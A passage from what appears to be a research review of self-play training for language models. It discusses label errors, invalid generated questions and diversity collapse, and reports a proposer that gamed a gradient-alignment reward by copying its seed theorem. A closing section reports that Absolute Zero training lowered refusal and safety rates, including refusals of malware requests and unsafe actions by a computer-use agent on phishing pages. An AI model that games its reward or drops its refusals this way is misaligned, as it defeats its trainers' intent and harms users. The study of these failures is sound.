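| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The two-model version also declined after the third round. Its pseudo-labels had been getting worse from the start. In a separate check against GPT-4o's answers, their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

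### When wrong labels matter

A wrong majority can reinforce itself. Suppose four of ten rollouts give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. Training makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more frequent as problems get harder. A proposer that writes harder problems will therefore tend to get worse labels.

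*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model trained on science questions with majority voting ended up answering 0 to unrelated questions. In one reasoning trace, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its rollouts agreed, so it earned the full reward. R-Zero's filter would discard such a question in the next round because it drops questions on which all ten answers agree.

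Yet training with many wrong labels often works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to cancellation within a batch. Each problem pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the update is the sum of these pushes. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. In a batch 100 times larger, their combined push is then only about 10 times larger, while the push shared by the correct labels is 100 times larger. A wrong label has little effect even on the model's response to its own problem, because that problem's push accounts for less than 1% of the change in that response.

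To test this, Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the update from imperfect labels and the update from true ones, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The estimated cosine remained about 1 when they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length. Labels from majority voting gave a cosine of 0.997, because their mistakes had little in common from one problem to the next.

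True labels still gave better results in the end. After 20 training steps, a majority vote over 64 answers was right on 84.5% of MATH500 problems when the model was trained on true labels and 77.2% when it was trained on pseudo-labels, up from 74.7% before training. Wilson and colleagues also used an existing collection of problems, whereas R-Zero's proposer chooses which problems to pose. If it repeatedly relies on the same ambiguity, the resulting errors could push training in the same direction.

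*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) presents a simple way to interrupt the feedback, which is to take all pseudo-labels from one fixed, earlier version of the model. This made training much more stable without lowering performance. It is harder to apply to R-Zero, where the fixed version would have to label questions meant to be difficult for a later, better solver. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen base model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the update that true labels would give.

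Label accuracy alone does not explain when models trained with R-Zero start to get worse. A 0.6B model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving in the third round, when 48.8% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model only on data it generates may also reduce variety or amplify the model's biases.

### Questions without an answer

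A label cannot be correct if the question has no definite answer. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, check whether they were valid. Some questions lacked a necessary condition, used ambiguous definitions or contradicted themselves. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

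Huang and colleagues had hoped that the filter would also remove badly posed questions, since these often produce scattered answers. Instead, it lowered the share of valid questions, and only 27.64% of those that passed in the fifth round were valid. The drop implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The filter selects questions whose answers disagree moderately, and a missing condition can easily cause such disagreement.

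This also casts some doubt on how much harder R-Zero's questions became. Huang and colleagues tested one fixed solver on questions from successive rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver's accuracy fell from 59% on the first round's questions to 47% on the third's. If more of the later questions were invalid, accuracy would fall even without harder mathematics.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues prepared two training sets of 1,273 questions, with 766 valid questions in common. The original set also contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote to make the repaired set. Training on the repaired set gave an average of 49.91 on seven mathematics tests, against 46.54 for the original set. The base model had scored 46.17, so training on the original set had brought almost no lasting improvement. Because repair both removes bad questions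 and adds good ones, a third run on the 766 valid questions alone would have been needed to distinguish these effects.

R-Zero's repetition penalty also missed many repeats, because it compares wording rather than mathematics. Li and colleagues then ran R-Zero for ten rounds. Its score peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 in the tenth, far below the base model's. By then, even on valid questions, the most common answer was correct only 2.06% of the time.

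Their remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed, with a penalty for rejecting good ones. During self-play, the solver gives nine verdicts on each new question. If the share of "INVALID" verdicts, *u*, is above ½, the proposer's reward is ½ − *u*, so seven rejections out of nine give a reward of about −0.28. A question can earn a reward for making the solver disagree with itself only if *u* is at most ½, and it must also differ mathematically from a sample of other questions.

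R-Quest reached 51.92 in its tenth round, and at least 94.5% of its questions were valid from the fourth round on. A version without the validity check collapsed late in the run. The solver needed outside help at first, because it learned to recognise flaws from examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a related rule, in which the proposer is rewarded for the solver's failures only if a verifier has accepted the problem and its reference answer.

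### Answers from documents

Another way to improve the labels is to take them from existing text. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *SPICE*, a system from Meta in which one model again plays both roles. The proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer drawn from the text, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. The system used 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects.

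One document contained the sizes of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the model generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which could be read directly from the text. Later it generated a question about the distance from an imaginary planet to its star, which the planet's moon exactly covers during an eclipse. The correct choice, 149.6 million km, was the Earth–Sun distance in the document, but the solver needed geometry to find it.

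With *v* as the variance of the solver's eight scores on a question, the proposer earns

R = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

A question gets the full reward of 1 if the solver answers it correctly half the time. It gets about 0.37 if one answer in eight is correct, and about 0.04 if none are. A badly formatted question gets a penalty of 0.1.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE raised the average over eleven tests from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero. In an experiment that removed the documents, SPICE scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 with them. When Liu, Jin and colleagues changed SPICE's reward, it scored 40.7 with Absolute Zero's and 43.6 with R-Zero's. Favouring a solve rate of one half helped here, although it had not helped in Absolute Zero.

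The proposer takes the answer from the document, a source outside the model, but it may still misunderstand the text or ask an unclear question. SPICE's validity check covers only the format, so an ambiguous question can still split the solver's answers and earn the full reward. *WIST* (2026) describes a later system that uses the same arrangement with documents from the web.

### Several solvers and a trained judge

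When all ten answers agree, R-Zero treats a question as too easy, but the solver may be consistently wrong. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, therefore compare three solvers. Two are the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness in its output, and the third is a Llama model. Each answers ten times and puts forward its most common answer. A disagreement score is 0 if the three answers match, about 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all differ. The proposer's reward is

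R = min(p, 1 − p) + 0.5 × disagreement − repetition penalty

where *p* is now the share of all 30 answers that agree. Suppose the Qwen solvers answer A every time and the Llama solver answers B every time. Then *p* is 2/3, and the reward before the penalty is 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62. R-Zero, with only one of these solvers, would give 0.

The average on three sets of competition problems rose from 44.35 to 45.69, while accuracy on simpler school problems fell by 0.60 points. The gain is small, and some of it may come from the additional round of proposer training, since the R-Zero solver used for comparison was from the first round, before that training. Selvendran and Zhang ran only one round with the new reward, so they could not test whether it prevents R-Zero's later decline. The reward would also favour an ambiguous question if different models read it differently.

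Voting does not work for a task such as writing a letter, because two good responses are almost never identical. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model as a judge, which scores each response between 0 and 1. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a penalty for repetition. This reward rises with difficulty rather than peaking at an intermediate level, so an impossible task could receive a very high reward. The solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, which should exclude many of the impossible ones.

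A fixed judge may eventually be unable to tell a good response from a better one. Training it on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead build pairs of responses in which they expect one to be better because of how the models produced it:

- The solver's response should beat the proposer's response to the same task, since only the solver has trained to respond well.
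- A response assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

The judge learns to give the expected winner a higher score, but the expectations are not always right. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses, the solver's response won 87.9% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. The assembled response won only 21.1% of its comparisons in the first round and did not win a majority until the fourth.

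J-Zero nevertheless kept improving for ten rounds. With Qwen3-4B-Base, its average score rose from 44.91 to 54.38 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.58 to 20.81 on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, progress stopped after about three rounds, and the final scores were 1.66 and 4.44 points lower. The judge began as an existing 8B reward model, so the system drew on earlier training in assessing responses.

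### Does the data contain anything to learn?

Even a valid task with an ideal solve rate may teach nothing. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a system in which the proposer plants bugs in software for the solver to fix. If the proposer could write its own tests, it could include one that passes at random 20% of the time. The solve rate would then stay near the level that brings the proposer the most reward, however much the solver trained. Less extremely, the proposer could keep using one type of task, such as long multiplication, and lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improves. The paper recommends basing tasks on large amounts of varied real data and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

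Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, make a more general argument. They hold that self-play can continue to improve a model only if its data contain more and more *learnable information*, meaning patterns that a model of limited size and computing time can find and reuse. Their definition starts from the shortest description of the data X:

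min over P of ( |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] )

P is a model within the given limits, and |P| is the length of its description. The second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the model. For the P that minimises the sum, |P| measures the learnable information, and the second term measures what still looks random. A long row of zeros has little of either, while a record of coin tosses has a lot of randomness but no pattern to learn. Useful training data fall between these extremes. The same data can look random to a small model and orderly to a larger one.

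In practice, Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate |P| by comparing how well a model predicts each token when the token first appears in training and after training ends. If a token takes 3 bits to encode at first and 1 bit later, it adds 2 bits to the total. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit both times, so it adds nothing unless the model has memorised the result.

From this they derive three requirements: the proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver, the model must gain capacity or thinking time, and the system must look for new information outside itself. They do not think a fixed collection of documents, as in SPICE, is enough.

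Liu, Qi and colleagues ran experiments on code puzzles like those in Absolute Zero. Stronger proposers wrote puzzles with more learnable information, and induction puzzles contained more than the other two types. Over rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated instead of rising steadily. These results fit the claim but do not establish it. A stronger test would check whether the learnable information in one round's data predicts how much the solver gains from that round. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and that a pattern can be learnable without being useful for the task.

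The requirement to look for outside information is also relevant to whether self-play could create a general drive toward capability. Liu, Qi and colleagues suggest that the proposer should turn the solver's failures into search queries and build tasks from what it finds. Rewarding such searches would train a model to look for what it cannot yet do, which is much closer to seeking capability than writing a question that splits the solver's ten answers evenly.

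## SOAR and CompassPlay: rewarding measured or predicted improvement

A problem can earn a high learnability reward without improving the solver. SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL), which Sundaram and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore trains the solver on the proposed problems and measures whether it gets better. This takes a lot of compute, because every reward requires several training runs. CompassPlay, from September 2026, replaces those runs with a calculation that predicts whether a problem would help.

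### How SOAR measures improvement

SOAR starts from problems that the model almost never solves. Sundaram and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and kept only the problems for which all 128 were wrong. This left 719 of 5,000 competition problems from the MATH collection. They split these at random into training and test halves, and did the same with two other collections, HARP and OlympiadBench.

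The proposer and the solver begin as copies of the same model. Each step of the proposer's training then runs as follows:

1. The proposer writes 256 problems with answers, and the program divides them into four sets of 64.
2. A copy of the solver trains on one set for ten steps, with eight problems per step.
3. The copy attempts 64 hard problems drawn from the training half.
4. The set's reward is the copy's accuracy on those problems minus the solver's accuracy before the ten steps.

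The program repeats the training and the test four times for each set, averages the results and throws the copies away.

Suppose the solver gets 2 of the 64 hard problems right before training. The four copies trained on one set get 4, 5, 3 and 4 right, an average of 4. The reward is 4/64 − 2/64, or about 0.031. If the other three sets earn 0.016, 0 and 0, their average is about 0.005, and the first set has an advantage of 0.026. The update makes all 64 problems in that set more likely, including any that contributed nothing, so training can separate the useful problems from the rest only over many steps.

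The proposer never sees the hard problems. It receives the same prompt at every step, with example subjects and formatting instructions. In early trials, Sundaram and colleagues also included sample questions in the prompt, and the proposer often copied them.

The solver has to improve along with the proposer, or the proposer would learn only what helps a beginner. When the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01, a gain of only about two thirds of a problem out of 64, the program promotes one of the copies trained on the best set to be the new solver. Later rewards measure improvement over the promoted solver, so problems that teach what it already knows stop earning reward. In one run on HARP, the reward rose from step 18 to step 27, fell after the promotion, and rose again from step 80 to step 86, before a second promotion. No run had more than four promotions.

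Under SOAR, a set of problems that taught the solver nothing would earn nothing on average, whereas AZR's reward could keep paying for them.

### Progress on problems the model had failed 128 times

Sundaram and colleagues saved the sets that had led to promotions, between 128 and 256 problems per run. They then trained fresh solvers on these "promotion questions" together with the hard problems from the training half. The table gives pass@32 on the test half, in percent, for this and several other kinds of training:

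| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems and promotion questions | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Hard problems and 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 |

On MATH, the promotion questions raised the score 9.3 points above direct training, about three quarters of the gain from 6,750 human-written problems. On HARP, they added 4.1 points, about half the gain from human-written problems. The questions from the HARP runs also raised pass@32 from 6.9% to 12.0% on OlympiadBench, which SOAR had not used for rewards.

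The untrained model could score 7.5% on problems it had failed 128 times because they were very hard for it but not all impossible. If its true solve rate on a problem were 0.25%, it would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, yet 32 new attempts would include a correct answer about 8% of the time. Sundaram and colleagues give a similar explanation. The problems remained hard, with single-attempt accuracy on MATH rising only from 0.5% to 1.7%.

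When Sundaram and colleagues quadrupled the number of rollouts in direct training, pass@32 on MATH reached 12.4%, a smaller gain than SOAR's. But this control doesn't match all the compute SOAR used. Each SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, before the final training on the promotion questions began.

The untrained proposer could already write useful problems some of the time. Solvers trained on its problems had very uneven results, but the successful runs did about as well as those with a SOAR-trained proposer. SOAR mainly made the proposer write good sets of problems more reliably, much as ordinary RLVR makes a model answer correctly more often.

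### Grounded against learnability rewards

To test whether the grounded reward mattered, Sundaram and colleagues trained three other proposers by the same procedure with a learnability reward. The solver attempted each problem 32 times, and an attempt counted as correct if it matched the proposer's answer, which nobody checked. A problem with solve rate *s* earned 1 − *s*, or 0 if every attempt failed, and each set of 64 problems received the average. This is close to AZR's formula, but the expected reward peaks at a solve rate of about 11% with 32 attempts, compared with 26% with AZR's eight.

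Each fresh solver then trained on the hard problems and 128 questions from one kind of proposer. With questions from proposers trained on the grounded reward, solvers reached a pass@32 of 19.1% on MATH and 11.2% on HARP, compared with 14.1% and 9.6% for the learnability reward. Some of the three learnability-trained proposers wrote very effective questions, but solvers that trained on questions from one of them made little or no progress on any of the three collections.

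That one collapse is weak evidence by itself. Sundaram and colleagues trained three proposers with the learnability reward and eight with the grounded reward, four on each of two collections. If exactly one of these eleven had been bound to collapse regardless of its reward, the chance that it would be among the three with the learnability reward was 27%.

The evidence for diversity collapse is stronger. Sundaram and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many meaningfully different items a collection contains. For 128 questions, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 128 if they are completely unrelated.

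| Source of the questions | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 34.91 |
| Grounded reward, trained on HARP | 34.66 |
| Grounded reward, trained on MATH | 31.99 |
| Promotion questions | 28.33 |
| Learnability reward | 10.82 |

The learnability reward reduced diversity by about 70%, while the grounded reward reduced it very little. Averaged over the three learnability runs, diversity fell as the reward rose.

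This could be because the two rewards treat repetition differently. A learnability reward scores each problem separately and adds up the scores, so 64 copies of the best problem would earn more than any varied set. A grounded reward depends on how much the solver learns from the whole set, which would probably be less for 64 copies of one problem than for 64 different ones.

Unlike these three proposers, AZR and R-Zero have some protection against losing variety. AZR shows its proposer earlier puzzles and instructs it to write something different, and R-Zero subtracts a penalty for similar wording. The experiment therefore shows what a learnability reward can do without such measures, not that every system with this reward loses 70% of its variety.

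R-Zero's repetition penalty can fail, however. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty kept falling during training while the questions became more repetitive. The penalty covers only one batch, so the proposer can return to a type of question from an earlier round. It can also turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same calculation. R-Diverse has another model translate each question into a short program and penalizes questions whose programs resemble earlier ones. With Qwen3-4B-Base, its mathematics average reached 50.68 after three rounds and 52.59 after five, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero. The problem is harder outside mathematics and programming. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey, lists diversity collapse as an open challenge for tasks without a verifier, where proposers tend to favour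 neat and familiar tasks.

### Filtering the problems

A better reward may not be enough to keep self-play stable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the rewards and the filter separately in a system like AZR. The solver had to predict the output of Python programs, and the filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The model's accuracy before training was about 14%.

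With the filter, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% under every combination of rewards tested, even when the solver's reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination, including one that checked all answers against the program's actual output. The training data had filled with programs whose output varies from run to run, which a solver cannot learn to predict under any reward. In a simpler language where each program has only one possible output, removing the filter did not cause this collapse as long as the solver's reward used the true output.

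Pu and colleagues call rewards "grounded" when they use the true output of a program. They did not test a reward for the solver's measured improvement, so their results do not contradict SOAR's. SOAR filters questions only by format, and it worked without checking whether they made sense. But its solvers trained on the proposer's questions for only a few dozen steps between the start and the last promotion, which may be too few for bad data to dominate.

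### Wrong answers and useful questions

Many of SOAR's questions were in fact flawed. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, assess samples from each source:

| Assessment | Untrained proposer | Learnability reward | Grounded reward | Promotion questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and solvable | 53.6% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Fully correct solution | 23.2% | 55.5% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
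| Ambiguous or missing information | 42.4% | 33.6% | 21.3% | 31.3% |

The promotion questions doubled pass@32 on MATH, although only 32.8% of them had a fully correct solution. The learnability-trained proposers produced correct solutions far more often, but their questions helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure and variety of the questions matter more than correct answers for a solver that has stopped improving.

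The results do not fully separate these factors, because the learnability-trained proposers wrote questions that were both more accurate and much less varied. The correct third of the questions may also have produced most of the improvement. If the proposer makes an arithmetic error, the solver's attempts will rarely reproduce it, so they will usually all be marked wrong and the question will have little effect on the weights. Training on the correct questions alone would test this.

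The solver earned a small reward for putting its answer in the required box, even when the answer was wrong, so some of the gain might have come from learning to format answers. But direct training on the hard problems gave the same small reward and produced a much smaller gain.

The trained proposer solved no more of the hard test problems than the base model did. Sundaram and colleagues take this as evidence that posing useful problems and solving hard ones are separate abilities. A person who cannot solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write good exercises on the chain rule, and a student may need those exercises first.

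The proposer was rewarded for making another model more capable, but did not get better at solving the hard problems itself. A test of ability cannot show whether its preferences changed, including whether it acquired a general drive toward capability. As in R-Zero, any preference the proposer acquired would not be present in the finished solver.

### Predicting improvement from gradients

SOAR needs 16 training runs to score four sets of problems. *CompassPlay* presents a way to score each problem separately without training the solver on it.

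The calculation uses the solver's *loss* on a worked solution, a number that falls as the solver becomes more likely to write that solution. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Let θ be the solver's weights and L_ref(θ) its average loss on a fixed set of reference problems with known solutions. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a newly proposed problem with a verified solution. After one small step on the new problem, the weights would be θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The benefit of that step is the fall in the reference loss:

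U = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg)

For a small step, the loss changes almost along a straight line, so

L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η(g · g_ref)

where g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss and the dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Substituting this into the first formula gives

U ≈ η(g · g_ref)

The error is of order η². A step that helps with the new problem should also help with the reference problems if the two gradients point in similar directions, but should have almost no effect on them if the gradients are at right angles.

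A problem can have a large inner product simply because its gradient is long. CompassPlay therefore divides by the lengths of both gradients and rewards the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Here is an invented case with only two weights and g_ref = (3, 4):

| Gradient of the proposed problem | Inner product with g_ref | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
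| (10, 0) | 30 | 0.60 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

The inner product is higher for the problem with gradient (10, 0), and the cosine is higher for the one with gradient (4, 3). In a comparison with one run each, using a slightly different type of gradient, the cosine's final results were 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics. But the derivation supports the inner product, and by using the cosine, CompassPlay ignores the predicted size of the improvement and considers only its direction.

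The formula also assumes that the solver trains by imitating a verified solution, but the solver actually trains by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Gradients from reinforcement learning would match the real training better, but when *CompassPlay* tested them, they gave lower accuracy. Using them for both the new and the reference problems also increased the compute used from 93 to 161 GPU-hours.

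The new reward still uses solve rates to decide which problems are eligible. A problem qualifies only if the solver gets it right in some attempts but not all. Among eligible problems, harder ones no longer receive a higher reward.

### Gains over Absolute Zero's reward

The first experiment used AZR's code puzzles and the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model, with one set of weights for both roles. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, none of which appeared in the proposer's prompt. The proposer still wrote Python puzzles, so the reward favoured those that should help with mathematics.

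Averaged over three runs and the last quarter of training, CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher than AZR's reward on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics. It was also ahead of the solver-only run on both subjects. However, each step took longer, and a full run cost 95 GPU-hours compared with 71. A comparison at equal cost is less favourable:

| Test | AZR's reward | CompassPlay |
|---|---|---|
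| Coding, steps 150–200 | 56.91 | 58.41 |
| Mathematics, steps 150–200 | 47.72 | 50.37 |
| Coding, after 69 GPU-hours | 56.90 | 57.86 |
| Mathematics, after 69 GPU-hours | 48.10 | 48.77 |

After 40 GPU-hours, CompassPlay was still behind on both. The gain in mathematics is also less certain than the smaller gain in coding, because the three CompassPlay runs had a standard deviation of 2.87 points in mathematics and 0.18 in coding.

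*CompassPlay* also compares its method with a new implementation of SOAR, because no public one existed. This version used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, and its final scores were 42.15 on coding and 33.16 on mathematics, both below the untrained model's. It differed from the original in five ways and was run only once, for a tenth of the steps that Sundaram and colleagues allowed. The run confirms that SOAR takes a lot of compute, but it is a poor test of how well SOAR works.

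Two systems from June 2026 use similar rewards. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) has a model plant bugs in real software and then repair them. The paper compares five rewards for the proposer by the share of 500 real software issues that the final model resolved. The starting model resolved 42.6% of them.

| Proposer's reward | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| 1 − p, where p is the solve rate | 47.4% |
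| 1 − 2\|p − ½\|, as in R-Zero | 48.2% |
| Variance of the scores, as in SPICE | 48.8% |
| Gradient alignment | 50.4% |
| Gradient alignment, favouring p near ½ | 50.6% |

Gradient alignment beat the SPICE reward by eight issues out of 500, which could be partly chance. Xiao and colleagues also found that the SPICE reward often selected bugs that depended on obscure details of a software library, which the solver sometimes fixed by luck. Gradient alignment more often selected common mistakes, such as a loop that runs one time too many. Also favouring tasks with solve rates near one half added almost nothing, which suggests that gradient alignment already excludes most tasks that are far too easy or too hard.

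*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to science questions written from textbook passages, with a reference set of 800 questions. With an 8B model, the gain in mathematics and physics was 7.23 points, compared with 2.55 when the proposer stayed frozen. For a 4B model, the average score was 33.54 with 800 reference questions, 33.15 with a frozen proposer, and 32.14 with only 100 reference questions. If there are too few examples, the reference gradient can point in a misleading direction, and training the proposer then gives worse results than leaving it frozen. CompassPlay worked with only 32 problems, but in a different setting.

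The reference questions could also be useful as ordinary training data. When Chen and colleagues trained a solver directly on their 800 questions, it got 86.5% of them right, but only 38.4% of about 9,000 similar questions it had not seen. The solver trained with INFUSER had memorised far less, scoring 41.9% on the 800 questions, but its 39.2% on the unseen ones was only 0.8 points higher.

INFUSER's reward started positive and dropped close to zero within about 20 rounds, even though the solver continued to improve. When Chen and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the proposer, the reward rose again. In normal training, the solver quickly learns what the new questions teach, so questions of that kind lose their value. SOAR's reward falls after a promotion for the same reason. A flat reward curve in such a system therefore does not mean that the proposer has stopped learning.

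### When the proposer copies the reference

The second CompassPlay experiment used Lean, the 3,323 target theorems from self-guided self-play, and separate models for the proposer and the solver. The proposer received a *seed*, a target theorem that the solver had already proved, and wrote a new conjecture from it. The experiment had no outside reference set, and the reference gradient came instead from the solver's proof of the seed.

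The proposer could therefore earn the reward easily by copying the seed. A copied conjecture can have the same proof as its seed, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and the cosine is close to 1. The proposer learned to do this, and 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies of their seeds by iteration 75, meaning that more than 80% of the distinct symbols and words across the two statements appeared in both. With a reward based on the solve rate, the share of near-copies was below 1% by iteration 40.

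Many of the copies differed from the seed only in the names they used, much as x + y = y + x differs from a + b = b + a. At iteration 39, these renamings made up 77.5% of the eligible conjectures. They add nothing new, even though they are valid, provable and perfectly aligned with the reference.

In self-guided self-play, the proposer sees only unproved targets, so an exact copy of one would usually earn nothing. In the coding experiment, the proposer could not copy the reference problems because it did not see them.

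The remedy multiplies the reward by a measure of novelty:

R = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the overlap between the conjecture and its seed, the number of distinct symbols and words they share divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 earns 0.095, while a different conjecture with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 earns 0.3. With the 1 − J factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150, and pure renamings fell to about 1%.

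The effect on the number of proved targets was small. After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the new reward and 2,010 with the solve-rate reward. With the new reward, it reached 2,010 after 93 iterations, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. A lead of only 21 theorems corresponds to such a large reduction in compute because the solver proves new targets slowly late in the run. Each method ran only once, so a repeat could change the order.

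Further runs removed one factor of the reward at a time. The last column gives the average lead over the solve-rate reward between iterations 15 and 115:

| Reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Extra targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Surprisingly, the run full of copies did no worse than the run with the solve-rate reward. In each iteration, the solver also attempted every unproved target, and it may have learned enough from those attempts to make up for the useless conjectures. The proposer's failure would have been easy to miss in the solver's results.

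## Safety test scores before and after Absolute Zero training

Because AZR trains a single set of weights, self-play could change behaviour that mathematics and coding tests do not measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, released in September 2025, Shuai Shao and colleagues looked for such changes. They use "misevolution" to mean that a system becomes less safe as it improves itself. They compared four AZR models published by Zhao and colleagues with their base models, the general and Coder versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They did not test the Llama version, which produced the trace about outsmarting humans.

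### Four sets of harmful requests

The tests consist of requests that a model should turn down:

- HarmBench has 400 requests for help with harmful behaviour. Shao and colleagues put them to the models directly, without any trick to get round a refusal.
- SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 questions covering a wide range of harms.
- HEx-PHI has 300 instructions, 30 for each of ten categories that the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit.
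- RedCode-Gen has 160 instructions to write malicious software, such as viruses and ransomware. Only the Coder models took this test.

Another language model judged each answer. On RedCode-Gen, the score is the percentage of requests the tested model refused. On the other tests, it is the percentage of answers the judge rated safe.

| Base model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | HEx-PHI | RedCode-Gen |
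|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | 59.0 → 56.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | 70.3 → 58.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every safety score fell after Absolute Zero training. The smallest drop, on HEx-PHI, was only eight answers out of 300, but SALAD-Bench has so many questions that drops of 6 to 9 points cannot be due to the particular questions it contains. On RedCode-Gen, the 7B Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards.

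A model's safe rate can fall without the model becoming more willing to help with harm. The base models have had little training to refuse requests, so some of their "safe" answers may have been too muddled to be harmful, and a model that gets better at working through requests can lose points for that reason alone. On HEx-PHI, a judge rates answers from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted everything below 5 as safe, even though the judge is instructed to reserve a 4 for answers with explicitly prohibited content. A model whose answers moved from 4 to 5 would therefore get a lower safe rate despite having complied both times.

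RedCode-Gen avoids this problem because broken or irrelevant code does not count as a refusal, so the Coder models did stop refusing. However, this is also the test most like AZR's training, which repeatedly rewarded the model for writing Python and never for declining to. Part of the drop in refusals may come from a habit of answering anything that looks like a programming task with code. The refusal rate also does not show whether the malware would work.

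Shao and colleagues then ran AZR's training themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps, repeating the HarmBench test every ten steps. The safe rate drifted down in both runs. They conclude that each step makes the model a little less safe, but the data can't establish that. A single score on 400 requests has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, and the published curves are smoothed, which would blur a sudden drop. The downward trend is probably real, though, because the HarmBench score also fell in the four published models, which makes six training runs in total. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of all six falling would be 1 in 64.

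### A computer-use agent with a tutor

The same study covers SEAgent, a 7B model that operates a computer by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. During training, a "curriculum generator" sets harder tasks as the agent improves. The agent only attempts the tasks, so it isn't rewarded for posing them.

Shao and colleagues tested the agent on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark in which either the user asks for something harmful or the computer presents a danger, such as a phishing page. The agent completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of cases before training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites, stayed at zero for social media, and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving CAPTCHAs. These individual percentages are rough because the 140 cases were divided among ten scenarios.

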